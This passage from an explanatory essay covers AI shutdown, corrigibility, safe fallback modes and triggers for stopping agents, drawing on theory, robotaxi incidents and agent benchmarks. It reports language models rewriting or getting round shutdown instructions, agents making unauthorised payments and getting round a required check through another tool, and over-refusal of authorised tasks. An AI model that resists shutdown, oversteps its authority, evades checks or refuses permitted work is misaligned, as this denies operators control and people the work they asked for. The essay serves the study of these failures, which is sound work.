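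This indifference creates two problems. The first is that the agent has no reason to make its successors stop on command. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort, and the agent won't make it, because the formula compensates it fully even if the machines keep running.

The second is that the agent acts as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more capable agent might similarly arrange its own shutdown after every disappointing result.

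Soares and colleagues left the problem open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of environments in which an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It proves that no single reward whose total the agent maximises can meet all five conditions in every environment in that class. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

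### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about a stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it went out.

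Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of as part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming the robot will make the best available choice next, even if someone forces it to do something else. Interruptions therefore don't bias its estimates in the long run. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the next action the robot actually takes, so forced stops do affect its estimates, but a small change to the update rule fixes this.

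The proofs require the robot to keep exploring every option, so a command to interrupt it must sometimes fail early on, although the command becomes more reliable over time. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the correct reward function, so their result does not help when the goal itself needs correcting. They were unsure whether the result could extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

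### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a negative result, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises in three parts. An agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent a press, an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out assumptions behind this result. For example, the agent must have transitive preferences, plan by reasoning backwards from its last decision, and care about tampering with the button only for the effects of doing so.

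Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. His proposed agent has preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. The database agent would rather remove 300 duplicates by evening than 200, so it has a reason to work well. But it has no preference between stopping at noon with 100 removed and stopping in the evening with 300 removed.

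Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the noon and evening plans, removing one extra duplicate under either plan would make it prefer that plan. An agent that lacks a preference still lacks one after such a small improvement. It therefore has no reason to spend effort on delaying or hastening its shutdown, since that effort would leave it with fewer duplicates removed whenever it stopped. The argument is weaker when resistance takes no effort. The agent also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

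Incomplete preferences can also conflict with other principles of rational choice. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance (2023)* proves that an agent whose incomplete preferences belong to a certain broad class must violate one of two principles. One is independence, roughly that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which the agent prefers. The other is that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If Thornley's agents have preferences in that class, designers will have to decide which principle to give up and check that the agent still handles risk sensibly.

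### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a version of the off-switch game where the machine learns a person's values from her choices. If she is fully rational, the machine always stays under her supervision. If her reasoning is limited, the machine must explicitly represent its uncertainty about her values, because a system that produces only a single best estimate may stop deferring. They also show that people may choose differently on different occasions when they cannot compare the options, and so appear irrational. They therefore want the machine to allow for people having incomplete preferences.

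For shutdown, they give the person's instruction strict priority over the task. The machine compares options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Obeying and completing nothing is then better than disobeying and completing a million tasks. Ordinary utilities can't represent this priority, because enough small gains add up to more than any fixed penalty. Mathematicians call this property of ordinary numbers the Archimedean property, which explains the "non-Archimedean" in the title. The priority applies to whichever instruction the person gives, so the machine gains nothing by provoking her into saying "stop".

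Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this preference would be hard for a machine to learn from data about people's choices. Strict priority could also make the machine useless if it is never quite certain that it will be able to obey, because any check that raised this probability by one in a billion would come before the task. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

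### What have researchers tried on trained systems?

Most of these results are theorems about ideal agents. The off-switch game and the work on corrigibility assume an agent that calculates expected values exactly. Q-learning and Sarsa are practical algorithms, but Orseau and Armstrong prove what happens to them after unlimited experience and report no experiments.

Researchers have tested Thornley's proposal by training small agents with a reward scheme called DReST, which reduces the reward for a course of action if the agent has already chosen others of the same length. The agent therefore learns to vary when it stops while still performing well at each length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports nearly optimal results for such agents in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. The results show that training can produce the intended pattern of choices, but a gridworld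 agent can't persuade its operators or edit the code that shuts it down.

Most tests on language models have used ordinary models without any of these designs. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which models working through a series of tasks learned that starting the next one would shut them down. Some models allowed the shutdown. Others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or circumvented the shutdown instructions and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence, so this is close to the opposite of the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues recommend.

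These were 2025 models in an artificial setting, and newer ones may behave differently. The models may have resisted shutdown only to finish their tasks, so their resistance doesn't show that they valued survival. Still, it shows that telling a model to allow shutdown doesn't reliably make it do so. Developers therefore also need a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot edit or disable.

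## What makes a mode safe?

Even a shutdown mechanism that works every time protects people only if the stopped state is safe. Stopping an agent that is reading files does no harm, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through an incision might do serious harm. Driverless cars offer some of the best evidence, because they fall back on public streets and their operators answer to regulators. In San Francisco, one car moved when it should have stayed still, and in a separate case many cars failed to move on.

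### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and came to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

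This pullover was a fallback Cruise had designed to reduce risk. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending on what the car had hit, where, and how severe the impact seemed. Here it misclassified the impact as a side collision and commanded a pullover. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

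*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing of the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving off. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. The car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet if a wheel had not started to slip. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car's movement and stopped the car, without detecting that somebody was trapped. A crude trigger therefore limited the harm after a more sophisticated one had failed.

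Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a car left in a traffic lane may cause another. But it requires accurate information about what is around and under the car, and in this case the software had just lost track of a person a few feet away. Staying still did not require that information. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so soon after a collision. He recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance, even if that holds up traffic.

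### The Waymo cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless cars stopping at these lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During a one-day power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests surged and the remote staff fell behind. In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) adds that a car waits until somebody answers. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

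To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a blackout raises the number received to 100, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait two and a half minutes. The staff are working as fast as before, and each car is following a rule that worked well in smaller outages.

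Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo reports that over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that an ambulance that met a disabled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late, and that another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that it missed many more because staff were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not clear the streets straight away.

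A single car waiting a few seconds at a dark junction does almost no harm. When hundreds of cars may request confirmation at once, each request also makes the other cars wait longer, so the harm from falling back rises with the number of systems doing it, although the threshold rule treats it as a fixed number c. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days and is now adapting it to the size of its fleet. It has added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to send its cars notice that an area has lost power, so they need to request confirmation less often.

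### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a widely used vocabulary for driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, a car might stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or return to a depot.

The best choice depends on the place and the fault. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a British vocabulary entry, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) might do better to halt at once.

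Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not involve the lowest possible risk. Koopman notes that SAE's definition requires only that the car be stable and stopped. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that the definition also allows the condition to vary with the kind of failure, so an engineer could take it to mean whatever state the car can still reach. Any car that stopped would then meet the definition, even if it always stopped in the fast lane.

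The Stanford article proposes separating what a car can achieve from what people should expect of it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, and it stops in its lane because it can't tell whether the shoulder is clear. That may be the best it can do, but the article counts it as a failure of the driving system because the engine, brakes and steering still work and the shoulder is free. If a broken driveshaft had stopped the car in the same place, the driving system would have met the expectation.

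This distinction still matters for regulation. In June 2026 a UN forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global ones. The drafters had changed "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition", a weaker claim. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the reporting rules, noted that the text required no report when a car reached this condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place.

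To define a safe mode for any AI agent, engineers need to decide what state would be acceptable for the people affected, and then check whether the agent can reach that state. They should not assume that whatever an agent does when it gives up is safe.

### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Control engineers have a precise method for falling back to a safe mode, called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the normal work because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly or proved correct stands by. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while the simple controller can still recover the machine. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on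 the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at speed v. The simple controller can only brake, with deceleration a, after a delay of τ seconds. It will stop in time if the distance d satisfies

d > vτ + v²/(2a)

The states that satisfy this inequality make up the recovery region. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop. At 60 metres, the complex controller can issue any command. If the car is 31 metres away and the monitor checks ten times a second, the car will be 29.5 metres away by the next check. That is too close to stop, so the simple controller has to take over now.

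For more complicated machines, engineers often describe the state as a list of numbers x, such as positions and speeds, and look for a region of the form

xᵀPx ≤ 1

P is a matrix chosen so that xᵀPx always decreases while the simple controller is running. A machine that starts inside the region therefore stays inside it, and if the whole region lies within the machine's safety limits, recovery is guaranteed. This guarantee holds however many errors the complex controller contains, as long as the switch happens before the machine leaves the region.

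The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 82.5 metres to stop instead of 30. A monitor calibrated for a dry road would switch far too late.

No comparable model exists for general-purpose agents. The state that matters to the database agent includes the records, the programs that read them, customers who have received an email and staff who have already acted on a report. Nobody has equations that predict how all of this will respond to an arbitrary command, so nobody can calculate where the recovery region ends. General-purpose agents also have no simple controller that can take over, because no small program can recover from everything an agent with access to a company's software might do.

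Some parts of the agent's environment allow reliable recovery. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, and if the agent's connection drops before the end, the database discards the unfinished changes. Similarly, a snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) lets engineers restore the machine to an earlier state. Where these methods apply, engineers can get something close to Sha's guarantee. Neither method can undo a sent email, which is a good reason to make irreversible actions a trigger.

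### What counts as doing nothing?

Researchers who train agents by trial and error have tried to manage without a hand-built recovery region. They instead penalise the agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The agent receives

task reward − β × d(sₜ, bₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, bₜ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference and β sets the size of the penalty. The natural baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing, but this turns out to be hard to define. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compared several baselines in gridworlds.

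The starting-state baseline is the world as it was at the beginning:

bₜ = s₀

But the world also changes for other reasons, and the agent has an incentive to prevent those changes. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Writing Nᵗ(s₀) for the state reached from s₀ after t steps of doing nothing,

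bₜ = Nᵗ(s₀)

An agent with this baseline leaves the sushi alone, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But it may undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

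The stepwise inaction baseline starts afresh at every step. It asks what would happen if the agent did nothing just this once, given everything it has done so far:

bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁)

Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. For a car on a sharp bend, doing nothing means keeping the wheel still and leaving the road. If the penalty counts only losses relative to that crash, the car could scrape several parked cars on its way round the bend without being penalised.

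The agent also needs a way to measure the difference d. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts the states that have become harder to reach. Let R(x, y) be γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps from state x to state y and γ is slightly below 1. If there is no way to get from x to y, R is 0. (When outcomes involve chance, R is an average.) The penalty is then the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

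d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(bₜ, s) − R(sₜ, s), 0), summed over every s in S

Suppose an account can be active, archived or deleted, and staff can move it between these states in one step, except that they can't restore a deleted account. Let γ be 0.9 and the baseline be an active account. Archiving it reduces the reachability of "active" from 1 to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deleting it reduces "active" from 1 to 0 and "archived" from 0.9 to 0, for a penalty of 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The agent therefore has a much stronger reason to avoid deletion, although nobody told it that deletion was bad.

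Relative reachability misleads when the number of lost states poorly reflects their importance. Suppose a clinic's computer has 1,000 colour schemes and one record of a patient's allergy, which is either present or erased, making 2,000 possible states. Ignoring discounting, an agent that permanently fixes the colour scheme makes 1,998 states unreachable. An agent that permanently erases the allergy record makes only 1,000 unreachable, so its penalty is about half as large. Designers can give some states more weight, but they have to know which states matter.

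Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took another approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent has a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. It doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect from goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best on that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers divide the total by a scaling factor and subtract a multiple of the result from the task reward. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. Turner and colleagues found that this penalty produced cautious but effective behaviour in gridworlds even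 when they generated the auxiliary goals at random.

But attainable utility preservation protects other people only when harm to them also affects what the agent could achieve. The booking agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could still do almost everything it could do before, so its penalty would be close to zero unless one of the auxiliary goals happened to involve the stranger's place on the list.

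To apply any of these penalties, an agent must predict, or learn from experience, what would happen if it did nothing. It therefore needs some of the knowledge whose absence makes the Simplex architecture hard to apply outside well-understood machines. These methods are not ready to choose safe modes for an agent working in a company's systems, but engineers who choose those modes by hand can still use the idea of preserving options.

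### Halfway through moving a database

Suppose the company asks its agent to move 10,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one, in batches of 500. For each batch, the agent locks the accounts so that customers can't place orders, copies the records, deletes the old copies, connects the website to the new copies and unlocks the accounts. At 10 pm it has completed 12 batches and copied 200 accounts from the thirteenth. It then notices that some foreign phone numbers have lost their leading zeros. The company may have chosen this format, or the conversion may be faulty. The database manager will be back at 8 am.

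If the agent stops, 500 customers will be unable to order all night. If it stops without telling anyone, the customers may have to wait even longer.

Undoing the work is also risky. Restoring the accounts from a backup made at 6 pm would erase four hours of orders. Copying the accounts back from the new database would preserve the orders but would not restore any missing zeros. The agent could write a program to combine the phone numbers from the backup with the orders from the new database, but it would then be running new, untested code when it had reason to doubt its earlier code. Cruise's car had a similar problem, because its fallback was a complicated manoeuvre that relied on the software's faulty reading of the crash.

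Finishing the move would put every account in one place, but if the conversion is faulty, it would damage up to 3,800 more accounts. Asking the manager would settle the matter, but the agent has to leave the accounts in some state while it waits for an answer, and stopping partway through a batch would leave them in a bad one.

To compare these choices, suppose the conversion has a 20% chance of being faulty, and staff would need three minutes to repair each damaged account. Keeping 500 customers locked out does as much harm per hour as losing 5 hours of staff time, and running both databases side by side does as much harm as losing 1 hour.

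| Choice at 10 pm | Expected cost in staff hours |
|---|---|
| Stop at once and ask | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Finish the whole move | 0.2 × 3,800 × 3 minutes = 38 |
| Finish the current batch, then ask | 0.2 × 300 × 3 minutes + 10 × 1 = 13 |
| Undo the move | Four hours of orders, or an untested repair |

The best choice is to finish the batch and then ask. This puts 300 more accounts at risk, but it leaves the system in a state where waiting does little harm. On these numbers, stopping at once is worse than ignoring the doubt and finishing the move, even though stopping looks the most cautious.

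Once the batch is complete, finishing the rest of the move would lose an expected 35 hours, so waiting is better only if an answer arrives within that time. If the manager were away for a week, the agent would need somebody else to ask or a different plan.

Much of the difficulty comes from an earlier decision to delete the old copies during the move. If the agent had kept them until the manager had checked the new database, staff could easily have repaired the phone numbers from the originals. The engineers could also have made each batch a transaction, but an ordinary transaction covers only one database, so they would still have needed to keep the old copies until the new database had saved the batch.

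The example suggests a graded set of modes, which engineers could define and rehearse before the move begins.

| Mode | What the agent may do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy only | Continue moving accounts, but delete nothing | The doubt concerns a detail that staff can repair from the originals |
| Close the batch | Complete the current batch and start no others | A more serious doubt arises partway through a batch |
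| Hold and ask | Read both databases, collect examples of the problem and wait | The batch is complete and somebody can answer in time |
| Hand over | Nothing, while an on-call engineer or a tested script takes control | The time limit has passed, or the agent itself seems unreliable |

An agent doesn't have to pass through these modes in order. If an intruder has taken control of it, for example, staff should cut off its access at once rather than let it complete a batch. This is safe only if the batch can be completed or reversed without the agent.

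### Five properties of a safe mode

Engineers can use these cases to judge a proposed safe mode before an agent needs it. It should have five properties:

- The system can reach it from its current state. SAE International gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and needs a backup just to reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers should therefore test the switch from awkward states, such as the middle of a batch, as well as from an idle system.

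- It is tolerable for as long as it lasts. A tram or bus can easily absorb a 20-second stop, but one San Francisco transit vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo car. The design rule that a spacecraft's safe mode should typically last 14 days is useful because it gives a number. An agent's safe mode needs one too, along with a plan for what happens when the time runs out.

- It does not depend on the part that may have failed. An agent that doubts its own code should not write the recovery script, and an agent whose judgement is in question should not decide when to resume. A person or a separate program should be able to start the fallback and complete it without the agent's help.

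- It remains tolerable when many copies enter it together. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and may all react to the same event. If a supplier changed a date format overnight, thousands of database agents could send their questions to the same few engineers by morning. A test with one agent would not reveal this, so engineers need to simulate the whole fleet. San Francisco has asked regulators to scale emergency-planning requirements with fleet size for similar reasons.

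- It has a way out. Somebody must have the authority, information and time to restart the system or remove it. During the blackout, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, and first responders moved at least four stranded cars themselves. At a later hearing described by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, the city and Waymo agreed that companies rely too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars.

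## How can a system tell that it should fall back?

A safe mode helps only if something switches the system into it in time. In the database example, the agent noticed that some phone numbers had lost their leading zeros. If it hadn't, it would have moved all 10,000 accounts, and a trigger that relies on the agent reporting doubt would never have fired. Engineers can also set triggers that don't depend on the agent's doubt, such as requiring a person to check a sample after every thousand accounts.

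### Using the system's own confidence

The threshold rule requires an estimate of p, the probability that an action is right. The obvious estimate is the system's own confidence. Engineers can ask a language model for a percentage, or put the same question to it several times and count how often the answers agree. The system then acts when its confidence is high and declines or asks when it is low. Researchers call this selective prediction, and Chow's reject option is an early example.

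Even a well-calibrated system can't use its confidence to decide when to fall back if that confidence never varies. Suppose two agents each compare 1,000 pairs of customer records and get 950 right. One reports 95% confidence in every pair. The other reports 99% for 900 pairs, of which it gets 891 right, and 59% for the remaining 100, of which it gets 59 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can use its confidence to pick out doubtful pairs. If it sends those 100 pairs to a person, its error rate on the rest falls from 5% to 1%.

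Calibration also describes only the kind of cases on which engineers measured it. Suppose a simple model estimates whether an account is abandoned. It learned from accounts that had been idle for up to five years, and it computes its confidence as

1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

where the score s is the number of idle years minus 2. At four years the model is 88% confident. At twelve years it is 99.995% confident, although it has never met such an account. Perhaps the company keeps its oldest accounts for legal reasons and nobody should touch them. The formula extends the pattern from familiar cases and contains nothing that lowers confidence when the data run out, so the model is most confident where it has no experience at all. Large neural networks are far more complicated, but they can fail in the same way.

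Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common method turns each input into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the nearest training examples and raises an alarm if the distance is too great. This would catch the twelve-year-old accounts, and it resembles the similarity check in the agent that Plaut and colleagues designed. But it can also raise an alarm over a new customer's name, which is harmless, and miss a routine request to empty the archive on the day when the archive holds the only copy of the records. Such a detector is also hard to apply to a language model trained on much of the public internet, because very little text is unfamiliar to the model, even when the company's situation is new.

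### Do language models stop when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and others which found that, with the right prompt, language models can estimate their own chance of being correct, and that larger models are better calibrated. It also cites several studies in which the confidence that models expressed in words was unreliable outside the settings where researchers had tuned it.

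Their own tests concern abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by expressing doubt or asking for more information. They gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on some datasets to nearly zero on a medical one, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

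Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained correctly 24% less often on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science, which featured most in their training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not make it abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less. The comparison covers only two models, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

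The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models' internal states indicate that a problem has no solution but their answers don't. A trigger could therefore check for doubt in the reasoning instead of in the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this and found more expressions of uncertainty but also more false alarms, particularly for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to question itself at length. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped with less effort and added few false alarms.

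These tests involve a single reply, which a reader can check before using it, but an agent may do harm before anyone reads anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task, while the other differs by a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory records. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

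The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. They were no more careful when a task would change something, stopping correctly in 58.5% of such tasks compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

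In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent saw the sign in a tool's output and carried on. It had the information it needed but failed to treat it as a reason to stop.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 55 tasks in which there is no attacker and the user means well, but the request is vague or urgent, or calls for something irreversible. The agent can work with files, email, databases and other tools, and an evaluator judges whether harm occurred in the simulated environment. A safe agent would investigate first, then narrow the task, ask a question or refuse a destructive default. The overall rankings average these tasks with four families of deliberate attack, so they are a poor measure of how a model handles ordinary ambiguity. Against instructions hidden in web pages and emails,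 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for avoiding harm but below 25 for recognising the attack, so a good outcome is weak evidence that a system's trigger for falling back works. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents also overstep when harmless instructions leave something out, by acting on the wrong target or doing more than the user intended.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), published in October 2026, is the most direct test of whether agents ask before acting. It presented ten models with 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, fits that request, but deleting it permanently may not. When the models judged a proposed action, making it irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the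 model.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out and an option to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even so, engineers should measure how often an agent asks while it is working, because its answers about hypothetical actions may make it look more careful than it is.

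A model's judgement about whether to act depends on how the question is worded. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points, although Claude Opus 4.8 shifted by only 4.2. If a system decides when to fall back by asking the model whether to proceed, a small change in wording could therefore make it fall back much more or less often.

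### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

Engineers can base triggers on what the agent is about to do rather than on its confidence. The database agent might have to ask before any deletion, however sure it is. A scope limit could confine it to one table, and a spending limit could cap its daily payments. A separate program could also check the agent's conclusions and stop it if the program's own results differ.

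| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting records, emailing customers or changing permissions | A mistaken deletion that the agent is sure about | Harm from an action nobody listed, such as archiving an account that a customer is using |
| Ask before spending more than $200 in a day | A large payment to the wrong supplier | A wrong payment of $150 |
| Block changes outside the accounts table | An accidental change to billing records | A wrong change inside the accounts table |
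| Stop if a separate query finds recent orders on an "old" account | A misread column of login dates | An account that is in use but has no recent orders |

All these triggers would still work if the agent were 100% confident and wrong. But they can't detect a harmful action that looks permissible from the outside, where the agent's own doubt may be the only warning. A company therefore has good reason to use both the triggers and the agent's doubt.

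Limits on how much an agent can do without asking need to apply to a running total. If an agent only has to ask before deleting more than a hundred records in a single request, it could delete over a thousand without asking by making twelve requests of 90 each. It may do this without intending to avoid the limit, since working in small batches is good practice.

Tests by Liu and colleagues illustrate the value of a spending limit. Three models tried to transfer $5 million that they should not have sent, and failed only because the simulated account's low balance acted as an unplanned limit. One of the three, GPT-5.1, and a fourth model, GPT-5.2, also each sent $500 without authorisation after acknowledging that the payment verification tool was missing. In a separate task, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. A model can bypass a rule attached to one tool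 if another tool can do the same thing, so engineers should enforce the rule where the effect occurs, for example in the database's permissions.

A rule also has to respond to the action, not the words that describe it. To show how a good score can mislead, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that scans a scenario for risky words and for phrases that signal missing information. The rule, written after Pochampally had seen the scenarios, agreed with human judges in 69.1% of them, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in an important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

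Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested triggers that depend on what an operation requires. Their program intercepts each command before it runs and makes three checks:

- Does the command have all the information it needs? "Give Sarah a bonus" does not specify which Sarah, how much or why.
- Can the program confirm the facts on which the command relies, such as whether an earlier step worked?
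- If the command makes a commitment or a major change, has the user approved that exact action?

A separate language model checks for approval. It reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot pass on reasoning that led it to a mistake. If a check fails, the program blocks the command and records what is missing.

They tried this on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios involving staff records and computer infrastructure. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 the task was authorised and the user had given everything the agent needed. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which something blocked the action, and the second is the percentage of authorised tasks that the agent completed.

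| Model | No instruction to pause | Instruction in the prompt | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |

With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 completed hardly any of the authorised tasks, although the user had clearly approved them. The separate program blocked more of the hazardous actions for every model and let most authorised work continue, though Llama completed fewer authorised tasks than it had without any safeguard. Some of the roughly 10% of hazardous cases that the program did not block may have been harmless, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this gap to cases where the agent refused without issuing a command for the program to block.

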